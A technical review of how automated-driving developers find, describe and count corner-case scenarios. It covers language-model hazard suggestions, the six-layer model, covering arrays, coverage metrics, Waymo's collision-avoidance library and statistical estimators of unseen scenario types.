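Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that lists of examples are subjective and ignore what a particular system has learned. One taxonomy classifies a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as a sensor reading x with a correct label y that has almost no probability under the distribution P of the training data, or P(x, y) ≈ 0. Fog is then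 a corner case for a system trained only in clear weather, until its developers add enough foggy images to the training data.

Developers can use this definition to search for cases by having software scan recordings for images unlike the training data. But the definition misses familiar dangers. A row of parked cars may look ordinary even though a child could run out from behind one. Schmidt and colleagues recognise that such cases require prior knowledge or information from earlier images, and leave them to future work.

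### Asking language models for hazards

Testers want more varied corner cases than they have. In the 2025 survey *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, 58.9 percent of responses mentioned a lack of diversity. Language models can suggest hundreds of cases in minutes, and several studies have measured how good those suggestions are.

Many of the entries that language models suggest are wrong or need correction. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites one study in which 64 percent of a model's answers contained useful information, and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had four models write HAZOP worksheets for a piping system. All four worksheets scored above 86 percent for similarity to an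 expert's, but only 19 to 37 percent of the scenarios were semantically valid. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now several generations old, but the result shows that resemblance to an expert's list is a poor test of quality.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, on car-industry hazard analyses of vehicles that produce drive force when they should not. Given a few examples, the models named the people at risk almost perfectly. But no model scored above 0.2 out of 1 for describing how the hazard would arise in the given situation. They often left out circumstances such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility, which someone compiling a list of triggering conditions needs.

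The low scores may be partly due to details missing from the scenarios. In one published example, only the expert's answer mentions a downhill road, but the scenario printed beside the two answers doesn't mention a slope.

Errors in rating hazards can also shorten a list. Car makers assign hazards to risk classes, and the lowest class requires no special safety measures. When Wu and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning, the models wrongly put 41.0 percent of the more serious hazards in this class, up from 14.9 percent. An engineer who trusted those ratings would stop working on hazards the search had already found.

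Models can also find things that experts have missed. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports valid links between losses and hazards that were missing from the worked examples in the STPA handbook. For a radiation therapy machine, the model found every link in the handbook but also proposed too many false ones. False links take up reviewers' time, but they are easier to deal with than omissions because reviewers can see them.

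The clearest gains come from studies that test a language model's suggestions in simulation. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One language model proposed a layout, a second criticised it, and the simulator ran the revised version. The first model then varied layouts that had caused failures, or proposed something new. The researchers ran 512 of its layouts and 512 random ones from each of two generators, 50 times each. The robot failed more often on the language model's layouts than on the random ones.

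The model needed detailed instructions to do this. Without a description of the environment, it made obstacles larger than the rules allowed, and without a description of the robot, it put obstacles on the starting point. It only rearranged tiles and obstacles the researchers had already defined, so it could find new combinations but not new kinds of object. Two of the three layouts with the worst results were versions of the same idea, "Clustered Obstacle Isolation".

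### Telling new suggestions from repeats

A tool can generate many scenarios from very few originals. The one in *Txt2Sce* (2025) produced 4,373 valid scenario files from 33 scenarios based on accident reports, an average of about 130 from each. Such variations help test a known type of accident thoroughly, but they add few new types.

Hubert, Elghazaly and Frank (2025), in *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation*, propose a way to detect generated driving scenes that repeat real ones. They have a language model turn real scenes into unusual ones, then convert the descriptions into vectors and compare each generated scene with the real ones. Suppose a generated scene has similarities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40 to three real scenes, where 1 means identical. An earlier method used the lowest figure, 0.40, which makes the scene look original. Hubert and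 colleagues use the highest, 0.95, which shows that it is almost a copy. The score does not measure whether a scene is dangerous or even possible.

Developers can also compare generated scenarios with an existing list. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses Najm and colleagues' 37 pre-crash types and finds that 23 involve another road user and so suit its generator. This comparison can show gaps in the generator's output, but not whether a type is missing from the 37. There is no agreed alternative to such a comparison. In *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that all the earlier reviews they examined described validating scenarios as a major challenge because there are no standard measures of quality.

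A model's list may also make its readers less likely to notice omissions. Siddique argues that engineers who start from a model's analysis adopt its categories, spend most of their time checking its entries, and doubt themselves when they think of something it left out. He estimates, without having measured it, that checking would take 60 to 70 percent of their effort. He recommends that engineers write their own list first and only then ask the model what is missing.

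### Blind spots in each source

Siddique expects five experienced engineers analysing the same system to produce five different results, so another expert will usually contribute something new. But people who do the same job can share an assumption. At Uber, asking a test operator about jaywalkers would probably have been more useful than asking another software designer.

Posted videos come from a much larger group of people than any company's staff, but those people choose what to post and tend to prefer striking events. Czarnecki regards this preference as an advantage when looking for rare hazards. It also means recordings of people riding on the outside of moving cars are easy to find, while hardly anyone has filmed an earthquake from a bridge. Rarity also depends on location. People riding on the roof of a van are an edge case in North America but may be fairly common in parts of South-East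 Asia and Africa.

Videos posted by drivers are least useful for finding hazards that affect only machines. Black cars can disappear from lidar data, but a driver would have no reason to post a video of a black car in ordinary traffic. Developers are more likely to find such problems by studying their own sensors.

Language models learn from what people have written, including accident reports and published hazard lists, so they may repeat the experts' omissions. Because GOBI's first pass used GPT-4 and GPT-5 to suggest hazards, a similar model producing the same entries later would be weak evidence that the catalogue was complete. The number of videos of each hazard cannot be used to estimate statistically how many types are missing either, because it depends on what people choose to film and share.

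## Combining the lists into scenarios and counting them

To turn the lists into tests, engineers have to combine entries such as rain, a van and a cut-in. They need a consistent way to describe, count and choose among these combinations.

### The six-layer model

The six-layer model that Shinde and colleagues used to derive behaviours developed from an earlier four-layer model. Later researchers separated roadworks and other temporary changes from the permanent road, and added a layer for digital information. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) extended the model from motorways to cities. The table applies this version to a van that cuts in front of an ADS.

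| Layer | Typical contents | In the cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Lanes, markings, permanent signs, traffic lights | A two-lane motorway in a curve, with an electronic speed sign |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, vegetation, guardrails, street lamps | A guardrail |
| 3. Temporary modifications | Roadwork signs, covered markings, fallen trees | None |
| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, pedestrians, animals, balls | The ADS in the left lane and a van in the right |
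| 5. Environmental conditions | Light, rain, wind, wet or icy roads | Daylight, rain and a wet road |
| 6. Digital information | State of traffic lights and switchable signs, messages between vehicles | The speed sign shows 120 km/h |

Scholtes and colleagues compare the model to a board game. Layers 1 to 3 form the board, and layer 4 contains the pieces and their moves. Layers 5 and 6 hover above the board and influence everything on it. An engineer can use some layers without the others. Software that plans the vehicle's path may need only the road and the moving objects, while a test of the cameras also needs the buildings and the weather.

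Some things change layers. A falling tree belongs to layer 4, but once it lies on the road it belongs to layer 3. A traffic light is in layer 1, but its current colour is in layer 6. The boundaries were different in earlier versions of the model, and Shinde and colleagues still put signs in layer 2, so "layer 2" can mean different things to different teams.

The model describes only what someone could physically observe, not goals or norms. It can record that the van moved into the left lane, but not whether its driver should have waited or how the ADS should respond.

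### One cut-in at three levels of detail

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three levels of description, because experts looking for hazards need scenarios they can discuss in words and simulation requires numerical values. A functional scenario uses words: "On a two-lane motorway in a curve, in rain, a van moves from the right lane into the left lane, in front of a faster ADS." A logical scenario replaces the words with ranges of values, and a concrete scenario has a single value for each parameter.

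| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ADS | 80–130 km/h | 110 km/h |
| Speed of the van | 60–120 km/h | 90 km/h |
| Gap when the van starts to move over | 5–50 m | 20 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2–6 s | 3 s |
| Curve radius | 500–2,000 m | 1,000 m |
| Rain | 0.1–7.6 mm/h | 5 mm/h |

The logical scenario must also specify that the van is slower than the ADS, because the ranges alone would allow a van at 120 km/h to pull out in front of an ADS at 80 km/h. In Menzel and colleagues' method, engineers can add probabilities for the values and describe how parameters depend on each other, for example that lanes tend to be wider in tight curves.

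In the concrete scenario, the ADS approaches the van at 20 km/h and would hit it after 3.6 seconds if neither changed speed. The tester turns this scenario into a test case by adding pass and fail criteria, as *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains. The criteria might require that the vehicles do not touch and that the ADS does not brake harder than a set limit.

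Even six exact values don't fully determine how the van moves. It could drift over steadily, or start slowly and then swerve, and take three seconds either way. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) therefore distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix only the attributes from those that fix the whole trajectory.

A logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many concrete scenarios, since the gap could be 20 metres, 20.1 metres or anything in between. Counting them requires first reducing each range to a finite number of values.

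### Testing every pair or triple

Suppose the team describes the cut-in with ten attributes, adding the type of vehicle, the light, the surrounding traffic and the road surface to the six above. If each attribute has five values, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At ten seconds per simulation, one computer would need about three years to run them all, and 1,000 computers would need just over a day. With five more attributes of five values each, there would be about 30.5 billion combinations, and 1,000 computers would need almost ten years to test one version of the software on this one type of scenario.

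The number of pairs is much smaller. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten attributes, and each choice has 5 × 5 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 pairs. There are 120 ways to choose three attributes, each with 125 combinations, which makes 15,000 triples. A single test contains 45 pairs and 120 triples, so a fairly small set of well-chosen tests can include all of them. Mathematicians call such a set a covering array.

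A small example has three attributes with two values each. There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair.

| Test | Weather | Light | Vehicle that cuts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Car |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Lorry |
| 3 | Rain | Day | Lorry |
| 4 | Rain | Night | Car |

Across the four tests, rain appears with both day and night, and with both a car and a lorry. Every other value is also paired with each value of the other factors. But no test has a lorry cutting in on a rainy night, so an ADS that fails only in that combination would pass all four.

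For ten attributes with five values each, a set that covers all pairs needs at least 25 tests, because any two attributes have 25 combinations of values and each test contains only one of them. By the same reasoning, covering all triples takes at least 125 tests. Colbourn gives this general lower bound in a survey of the field. With five values, sets that small exist only for up to six attributes, so ten attributes need more tests, and some pairs or triples have to appear more than once.

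*Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) reports an array that covers all pairs of values for twelve five-valued attributes in 38 tests. A team with ten attributes can ignore two of the array's columns. For triples, *Improving upper bounds on the size of some covering arrays* (Shokri) cites a 2014 construction by Raaphorst, Moura and Stevens that needs 2q³ − 1 tests for up to q² + q + 1 attributes with q values each, or 249 tests for up to 31 five-valued attributes. Smaller arrays may exist for exactly ten attributes, so 38 and 249 are upper limits on the number of tests needed. According to NIST, the US standards institute, the smallest possible size is generally unknown.

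*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several tools that generate these arrays automatically, including ACTS and PICT.

### Failures that covering arrays can miss

*TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial testing assumes most failures need only a few factors to coincide. A later failure involving school buses fits this assumption, since it came from the interaction of two rules. But an array can expose such an interaction only if its attributes include the conditions under which both rules apply.

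An array that covers every pair can easily miss failures that need three or more factors. The 38 tests cover all the pairs but at most 38 × 120 = 4,560 of the 15,000 triples, so they leave out at least 69 percent of them. An ADS that stops detecting a cyclist only at dusk, on a wet road, beside a van with flashing lights might pass every test in an array of triples too, because that failure depends on at least four factors.

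An array can also include the right combination of classes but the wrong values. If one of the five classes for the gap runs from 14 to 23 metres, a tester who always uses 20 metres might never find a failure at 15. Testers also need to repeat combinations, because an ADS that fails one time in ten under a given pair of conditions will usually pass if the array includes that pair only once.

The team has to exclude impossible combinations, such as falling snow at 25°C, before it builds the array. If a tester deletes a test afterwards because it contains one, the array may lose several other pairs that only that test included.

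### How the division changes the count

If the team splits one of its ten attributes into ten values instead of five, the number of combinations doubles to 19,531,250. The pairs increase from 1,125 to 1,350 and the triples from 15,000 to 19,500. The minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair doubles to 50, because the finer attribute has 50 combinations with each of the others. A set of tests that covered every pair under the old division might now cover only 83 percent of the pairs.

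Dividing a factor into two separate attributes can instead reduce the number of tests needed. *M³-Test* (2026) covers models that answer questions about images. Testers alter both the image and the wording of the question, and each alteration has a family, such as blur, and a level of severity. Suppose the image and the text each have four families and five levels. If each combination of family and level counts as one value of a single factor, there are 20 image variants and 20 text variants, and covering all pairs takes 400 tests. If family and level are separate factors, the minimum drops to 25, but those tests no longer guarantee that every altered image appears with every altered question.

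Coverage percentages vary just as much. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) obtained coverage from 26 to 100 percent for the same simulated drives by changing which features they counted.

A combined score adds another choice. *WM-Cov* (2026), a measure for driving simulations, calculates coverage as

Cov = α · Σ w_d · Cov_d + (1 − α) · Cov_pair

Here Cov_d is the share of values in dimension d, such as the type of interaction or risk, that the tests include. The weights w_d add up to 1, Cov_pair is the share of selected pairs that the tests include, and α sets the balance between single values and pairs. If a set of tests includes every value but only 40 percent of the selected pairs, its coverage is 88 percent when α is 0.8 and 52 percent when α is 0.2.

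The total also depends on which situations count as the same. Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer (2017), in *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles*, generated motorway scenes from an ontology with 284 classes and 75 rules for the vehicles' behaviour. A scene is a snapshot from which a scenario can start. For three vehicles on one three-lane layout in good weather, with three possible positions per lane, the software produced 1,016 scenes. It counted two scenes as one if they differed only in that two cars had swapped places. Without this rule, the total would have been more than three times as large.

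Bagschik and colleagues also generated 652 road layouts with different traffic rules. If each layout allowed 1,016 scenes, there would be about 660,000 scenes, even with only three vehicles and one kind of weather. The ontology still left out some real situations, such as two motorcycles next to one lorry, because it ignored vehicle size.

Scenarios therefore cannot be counted until someone states the attributes, their values and the rules for excluding or merging combinations. Two companies can compare their totals or coverage figures only if they divide scenarios in the same way.

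### How many tests are enough and how many are possible

Testers can set a target based on driving distance instead of counting every combination. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) cites an estimate that demonstrating safety statistically would take more than 11 billion miles (18 billion kilometres) of driving. Much of that distance would be uneventful, and random routes would seldom include rare layouts such as roundabouts.

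In *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation*, Amersbach and Winner (2019) converted the required distance into an equivalent number of scenarios and estimated how many a developer could simulate. Under their assumptions, the required number was about ten times the number a developer could simulate. They expected that other ways of reducing the work could close the gap.

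A tenfold gap is small compared with the trillions of combinations in a detailed model, and cheaper computing would reduce it. But the conversion works only if the simulated scenarios can stand in for real driving. Amersbach and Winner list representative scenario catalogues and adequate sensor simulations among the remaining challenges. They also say that everyone involved must accept the coverage criterion, and more computing cannot achieve that.

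### Sampling from 152 trillion scenarios

In *Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems*, Birkemeyer and Schaefer tested how well small samples of scenarios find faults in adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. They described motorway scenarios with a feature model, which is a tree of elements with rules about which ones can occur together. They divided continuous quantities such as speed, rain and temperature into three classes each. The model had 197 features and allowed 152 trillion scenarios.

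They drew sets of 7 scenarios from this space to include every feature at least once, and sets of 80 to include every pair of features. They also used other sampling methods to produce sets of the same two sizes. They then ran the sets on 62 versions of the cruise control, each with one deliberate error, and measured the share of these versions that a set exposed by triggering a safety-critical incident. They averaged the results for each method over ten sets.

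The sets that covered pairs of features exposed more faults than those that covered single features, but they were more than eleven times as large, and random sets of the same size had similar median scores. The advantage of systematic coverage was more consistent results from one set to another, which matters to a team that will run only one.

In the small sets, drawing speeds and other values at random exposed more faults than using classes defined by experts, but the two methods performed about equally in the large sets. The experts had assumed that the system would behave the same way throughout each class, but it evidently did not. Results improved further when the software redrew the values until the traffic triggered the cruise control. Zhou and colleagues describe a procedure in which testers also choose the combinations first and then draw the values, often according to how frequently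 they occur in real traffic.

These results come from one driving function on motorways and from artificial errors. Real faults, such as a camera misreading a lorry's reflective panels, may depend on more features at once. *M³-Test* also cites research in which higher coverage of a neural network's internal states did not necessarily reveal more defects, and it instead evaluates tests by the failures they expose.

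### Comparing traffic patterns as graphs

Covering arrays need a fixed list of attributes, but the number of road users changes from one street to the next. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) therefore represents each traffic scene as a graph. Every road user is a point, and lines connect those that follow each other, travel side by side or face each other. The software leaves out lines between distant vehicles and lines that others already imply, such as the one between the first and last of three cars in a row.

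Mühlenstädt and Bause defined 18 small graph patterns by hand, including a cut-in, a cut-out and a line of vehicles at an intersection. They then used software to search larger graphs for these patterns. They compared 17,000 scenes from Argoverse 2.0, a collection of drives in six American cities, with 2,050 they generated in the CARLA simulator.

| Pattern | Argoverse scenes | CARLA scenes |
|---|---|---|
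| Cut-out at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| Oncoming traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One vehicle following another, with no others nearby | 31.8% | 42.3% |

A team that relied on these simulations would often test following a single vehicle but hardly ever a cut-out at an intersection. Even where both collections contained the same pattern, the vehicles' speeds differed. For example, when a vehicle had one car ahead and another beside it, the simulation had too few cases with the neighbouring car at 43 to 54 km/h.

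The 18 patterns covered 62 percent of the points in the graphs, so more than a third of the road users were in situations that matched none of them. Adding patterns would raise that figure but, as with attributes, their number would depend on where the researchers drew the boundaries between them. Most of the analysis uses single moments, which makes it difficult to distinguish a gentle lane change from an abrupt one. The paper's figures for patterns that occur together are less reliable because they include names, such as "overtaking" and "merging", that are not among the 18.

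Mühlenstädt and Bause also trained a neural network to convert each graph into a list of 192 numbers, with similar scenes close together. Testers can then look for real scenes that have no simulated scene nearby, without defining patterns first. They plot the results but give no coverage percentage for this method, which would require deciding how close two scenes must be to count as alike.

### Covering the volume of a parameter space

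The ranges in a logical scenario form a space with one dimension for each parameter, and each concrete scenario is a point in it. In *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) let each test stand for a small region around its point. Coverage is then the number of different tests with safe results divided by the number needed to fill the space. They acknowledge that assuming everyone will agree on the size of these regions is optimistic. The cut-in has six parameters, so halving the width of the region in every dimension would multiply the required number of tests by 64.

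Tests can cover most of the volume and still miss failures that occupy a small part of it. Suppose the ADS fails only when the gap is between 10 and 13 metres, the van changes lanes in less than 2.2 seconds, and the ADS is travelling faster than 127 km/h. These values make up 6.7, 5 and 6 percent of their ranges, so together they occupy 0.02 percent of the volume. The team could cover 99.9 percent of the volume and miss all of these failures. Random tests spread evenly over the ranges would hit this region about once in 5,000 attempts.

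The same failure could be more common than that on the road, because drivers who cut in closely may also tend to do it quickly. The volume gives all values equal weight, even though some occur more often in traffic.

The percentage even depends on the quantity used to describe the curves. Tests on curves with a radius of 500 to 1,000 metres cover 33 percent of the range from 500 to 2,000 metres. Measured by curvature, which is one divided by the radius, the same tests cover 67 percent of the range.

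Formal methods prove mathematically that a vehicle stays safe throughout a region, so they don't need to sample it. Zhao and colleagues rate these methods highly for coverage but lowest for realism, because the proof applies to a simplified model of the vehicle and its surroundings.

### Waymo's collision avoidance library

A developer can select scenarios by hand instead of trying to fill the space. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes a library of more than 13,000 scenarios that Waymo used before it started driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. In each, another road user does something surprising and the ADS has to respond urgently. About half involve pedestrians or cyclists. Waymo ran the scenarios in simulation, mostly with sensor data it had recorded on a test track.

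The engineers began by combining types of road user, positions, traffic controls and manoeuvres. They removed combinations that could not lead to a conflict or lay outside the ODD, and checked the rest against crash records and recordings of near misses. They also reused scenarios from Waymo's earlier service in suburban Chandler, then used data from the new cities to decide where to add more. Crowds of over 20 pedestrians, for example, were 50 times as likely in San Francisco, so the team created scenarios in which someone runs out of a group into the road.

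Kusano and colleagues rejected exhaustive sampling because including every possible appearance of objects might make the library hundreds to thousands of times larger, or at least 1.3 million scenarios. They left out variations they expected to make no difference. For a car pulling out of a driveway into the nearest lane, for instance, they did not vary the number of lanes beyond the second. Waymo uses other methods, such as hazard analysis and simulated driving, to find failures that such judgments might miss. A fixed library also lets Waymo's engineers compare one software version with the next.

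To pass, the ADS had to do at least as well as a computer model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. Waymo compared the numbers of collisions and likely serious injuries in 35 groups of scenarios and in two broader groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. The ADS passed in all of them. Grouping prevents good results with cars from offsetting poor results with pedestrians, but successes in some scenarios can still offset failures in others within the same group.

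The scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur on the road, and Kusano and colleagues say the tests are not meant to estimate a crash rate. Suppose a group has 100 scenarios, and the ADS crashes in four of them and the model driver in a different six. The ADS passes, but if its four are everyday situations and the model's six are extremely rare, it would crash far more often in traffic than the model driver. The selection also favours scenarios that can separate good drivers from mediocre ones over those that are very easy or impossible to survive, so the share of collisions in the library is not the share to expect on the road.

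The results can support the claim that the ADS handled each group of conflicts at least as well as the model driver. To estimate crashes per million kilometres, Waymo would need the frequency of each type of conflict, including types missing from the library. The tests also exclude sensor failures, conflicts that the ADS starts, and secondary crashes, such as a car hitting the ADS after the ADS has stopped to avoid someone else.

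Waymo checked the library against road tests by reviewing 419 simulated collisions. Each simulation showed what might have happened if a test driver had not taken over from the ADS. The library did not cover 106 of them, or 25 percent, and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in new ways. All 419 simulations came from unusually difficult moments, so the library did not necessarily miss a quarter of all conflicts. Waymo added scenarios for the missing cases. Kusano and colleagues expect the library to converge on a representative set, but they give no figure from a later review to show whether the gap had narrowed.

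## Estimating what recorded driving has not yet shown

Waymo used a second set of events, its simulated collisions, to find the gaps in its scenario library. Statisticians can also estimate what a collection lacks without a second set, from how often each type of scenario occurs in it. They need recorded driving already sorted into scenario types.

### Waiting for a type that nobody has seen

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) looked for a rule for when a developer may stop collecting driving data. They borrowed the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets of football stickers a collector must buy to get every player. With six equally common stickers and one sticker in each packet, the collector needs 14.7 packets on average, including an average of six to get the last missing sticker.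 If one sticker is much rarer than the others, the collector buys nearly all the packets while missing only that one.

In the driving version, each recorded scenario is a packet, and its type is the sticker. The developer counts how often each known type occurs. Hauer and colleagues then add one hypothetical type, give it a probability p, and scale down the other probabilities so the total is still 1. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type has turned up, including the hypothetical one, and repeats this many times. The result is the number of draws that was enough in a chosen share τ (tau) of the runs. If the developer has more recorded scenarios than that and no new type has appeared, the list counts as complete for types with a probability of at least p.

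When the hypothetical type is much rarer than the rest, a short formula gives almost the same answer. The chance that one sample is of some other type is 1 − p. The chance of missing the hypothetical type n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). Setting this equal to 1 − τ gives

n ≈ −ln(1 − τ) / p

For p = 0.0001 and τ = 0.99, the developer needs about 46,050 samples, which is −ln(0.01), or 4.605, divided by 0.0001. The table compares the formula with the simulated results for τ = 0.99.

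| Distribution | Known types | Rarest known type | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, motorway | 15 | 0.025 | 4,608 | 45,930 | 510,755 |
| 2, motorway | 45 | 0.003 | 4,594 | 46,561 | 512,982 |
| 3, city | 6 | 0.0019 | 4,634 | 45,881 | 460,993 |
| 4, city | 30 | 0.0001 | 62,250 | 63,862 | 458,658 |
| Formula | – | – | 4,605 | 46,052 | 460,517 |

Hauer and colleagues invented the first, second and fourth distributions. The third comes from real American driving data, which other researchers had sorted by hand into six types.

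When p is the smallest probability, the number of known types has little effect on how many samples are needed. Distributions 1 to 3 have between 6 and 45 types but need almost the same number of samples for p = 0.0001. Distribution 4 needs more because half of its known types have probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005, and the simulation runs until those appear too. The developer has already seen those types, so the smaller number from the formula is enough to find out whether an unseen type remains.

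In the last column, the results for the first two distributions are about 11 percent above the formula, although all their known types are common. They match the formula's value for p = 0.000009, so the cause may be a rounding error.

Distribution 2 stands for a collection of 50,000 samples, more than the 46,561 required. Hauer and colleagues conclude that, with a probability of 99 percent, no new type with a probability of 0.0001 or higher exists. The calculation supports the weaker statement that if such a type existed, a collection of this size would contain it 99 times out of 100. An engineer who was 99 percent sure beforehand that one existed should still think it about as likely as not after finding none in the collection.

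The result also applies to only a single missing type. If there were 100 unseen types, each with a probability of 0.0001, then after 46,050 samples the developer would have a 99 percent chance of having found any given one, but only a 37 percent chance of having found all 100. The developer would at least have had a warning, because dozens of new types would have turned up along the way, many of them only once or twice.

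### Types seen only once

Alan Turing and Irving J. Good used this kind of warning at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, in the 1940s. They wanted to estimate the "missing mass", the total probability of everything a sample has not shown, as *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) explains. The Good–Turing estimate is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of samples.

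Suppose a developer has recorded 50,000 scenarios, and 20 types occur only once. The estimated share of future scenarios that belong to a type not on the list is 20/50,000 = 0.0004, or about one in 2,500.

This works because we can treat each scenario in the collection as if it had come last and check whether its type occurs among the other 49,999. For 20 of the 50,000 scenarios, it does not. Each of those 20 would have been a new type when it was recorded, so the next scenario should have about a 20 in 50,000 chance of being a new type.

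The estimate, unlike the coupon collector model, accounts for many rare types at once. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that the circumstances that trigger dangerous behaviour may have a "heavy tail", meaning very many kinds that are each rare but together fairly common. Finding enough of them might then cost too much, even if the system handles every known hazard well.

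For example, suppose 10,000 types each have a probability of 0.00001, so that together they make up 10 percent of all scenarios. A developer who looked only for types with a probability of at least 0.0001 would ignore them all. After 50,000 samples, about 6,065 of these types would not have occurred, and their total probability would be 6.1 percent. About 3,033 others would have occurred exactly once, and dividing 3,033 by the 50,000 samples also gives 6.1 percent.

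The estimate is less certain when nothing is known about the distribution. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case risk, a measure of squared error, at about 0.6/n for n samples. For 50,000 samples, that is a typical error of 0.35 percentage points, almost nine times the estimate of 0.04 percent in the first example. With only 20 types seen once, the real error is probably much smaller, but a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution has to allow for the larger one.

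Seeing a type once is also too little for training or testing a system on it. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, therefore measure the total probability of all types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. They relate this share, B, to a system's accuracy:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on well-supported types + B × accuracy on the others

If B is 10 percent and a detector is right 99 percent of the time on well-supported types but 60 percent on the rest, its overall accuracy is 95.1 percent. Improving it on the well-supported types could add at most 0.9 percentage points.

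Pal and colleagues tested the measure on data from wearable motion sensors and on hospital records. In one set of sensor data, they divided 1,533 short recordings first into 14 activities, then into 44 and 78 states by adding the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement. The share with too few examples rose each time. With a still finer division and a minimum of five examples, it reached about 95 percent. They calculated these figures from the observed frequencies, which give every unseen state a probability of zero, rather than from Good–Turing estimates.

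### Estimating the number of missing types

A missing mass of 0.0004 could consist of a few types or thousands. In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao published a way to estimate the number of unseen types, now known as Chao1:

unseen types ≈ f₁² / (2f₂)

Here f₂ is the number of types seen exactly twice. If 10 types occur twice in the developer's collection, there are about 20² / 20 = 20 unseen types. If only two do, there are about 100. The Good–Turing estimate is 0.0004 in both cases.

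The formula is easiest to derive when N types are equally common and each occurs λ times on average. About Ne^(−λ) of them will be missing from the sample, Nλe^(−λ) will occur once, and Nλ²e^(−λ)/2 will occur twice. Squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice gives Ne^(−λ), the number missing. When some types are rarer than others, as in traffic, the formula tends to underestimate the number missing, so statisticians treat the result as a lower bound.

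In *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios*, a master's thesis written with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Celin (2019) applied estimators from biology to driving, with scenario classes in place of animal species. The data came from 20 people who drove a fixed 46-kilometre route near Amersfoort in the daytime and in dry weather. Celin divided the road around the car into 12 cells (three lanes by four distance bands), reaching 15 metres ahead and behind. Each pattern of occupied cells was a class. Each class is therefore a snapshot from which a scenario could start, and leaves out what the vehicles do next.

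With at most six other vehicles, 2,510 patterns are possible. The 23,412 samples contained 616 of them.

| Vehicles nearby | Possible patterns | Patterns seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 79 | 79 |
| 3 | 220 | 215 |
| 4 | 495 | 252 |
| 5 | 792 | 66 |
| 6 | 924 | 4 |

By this count, the collection is 24.5 percent complete. When Celin gave patterns with up to three vehicles twice the weight of the others, completeness rose to 32.4 percent. Because 163 patterns occurred only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 163/23,412, or 0.7 percent. The missing three quarters of the patterns would therefore probably account for less than one in a hundred future samples from the same route. Whether the collection is good enough depends on how dangerous the crowded patterns are, which neither completeness nor missing mass measures.

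Since 77 patterns occurred twice, Chao1 gives 163² / 154, or about 173, unseen patterns, for a total of 789. Celin also used three estimators that are more elaborate than Chao1 and allow for some classes being more common than others. They gave totals of 1,182, 1,812 and 4,494, with completeness falling from about 51 to 14 percent. The number of arithmetically possible patterns, 2,510, lies between the last two estimates, although some of those patterns may never occur on that route.

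For patterns with up to three vehicles, the same estimators gave 295, 306 and 307, close to the 299 that are possible. The drivers had already met 294 of these. The estimators agreed when few patterns were left to find, but differed almost fourfold when many were still missing, which is when a developer would have had more use for the estimates.

The analyst's choices also affect the estimate. The lowest of the three totals came from a method that separates common classes from rare ones, usually with a cutoff of 10 occurrences. Celin used a cutoff of 150 for the full data, which brought the total closer to another estimator's result, and noted that a smaller cutoff would have lowered the total.

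Whether the numbers of rarely seen patterns are rising or falling may be a simpler and more dependable guide to whether more driving is needed than an estimate of the total. In the three-vehicle case, the numbers of patterns seen once, twice and three times were falling by the end of the recording, as repeated sightings moved patterns into higher counts. In the full data, all three numbers were still rising, so a developer would know to keep driving.

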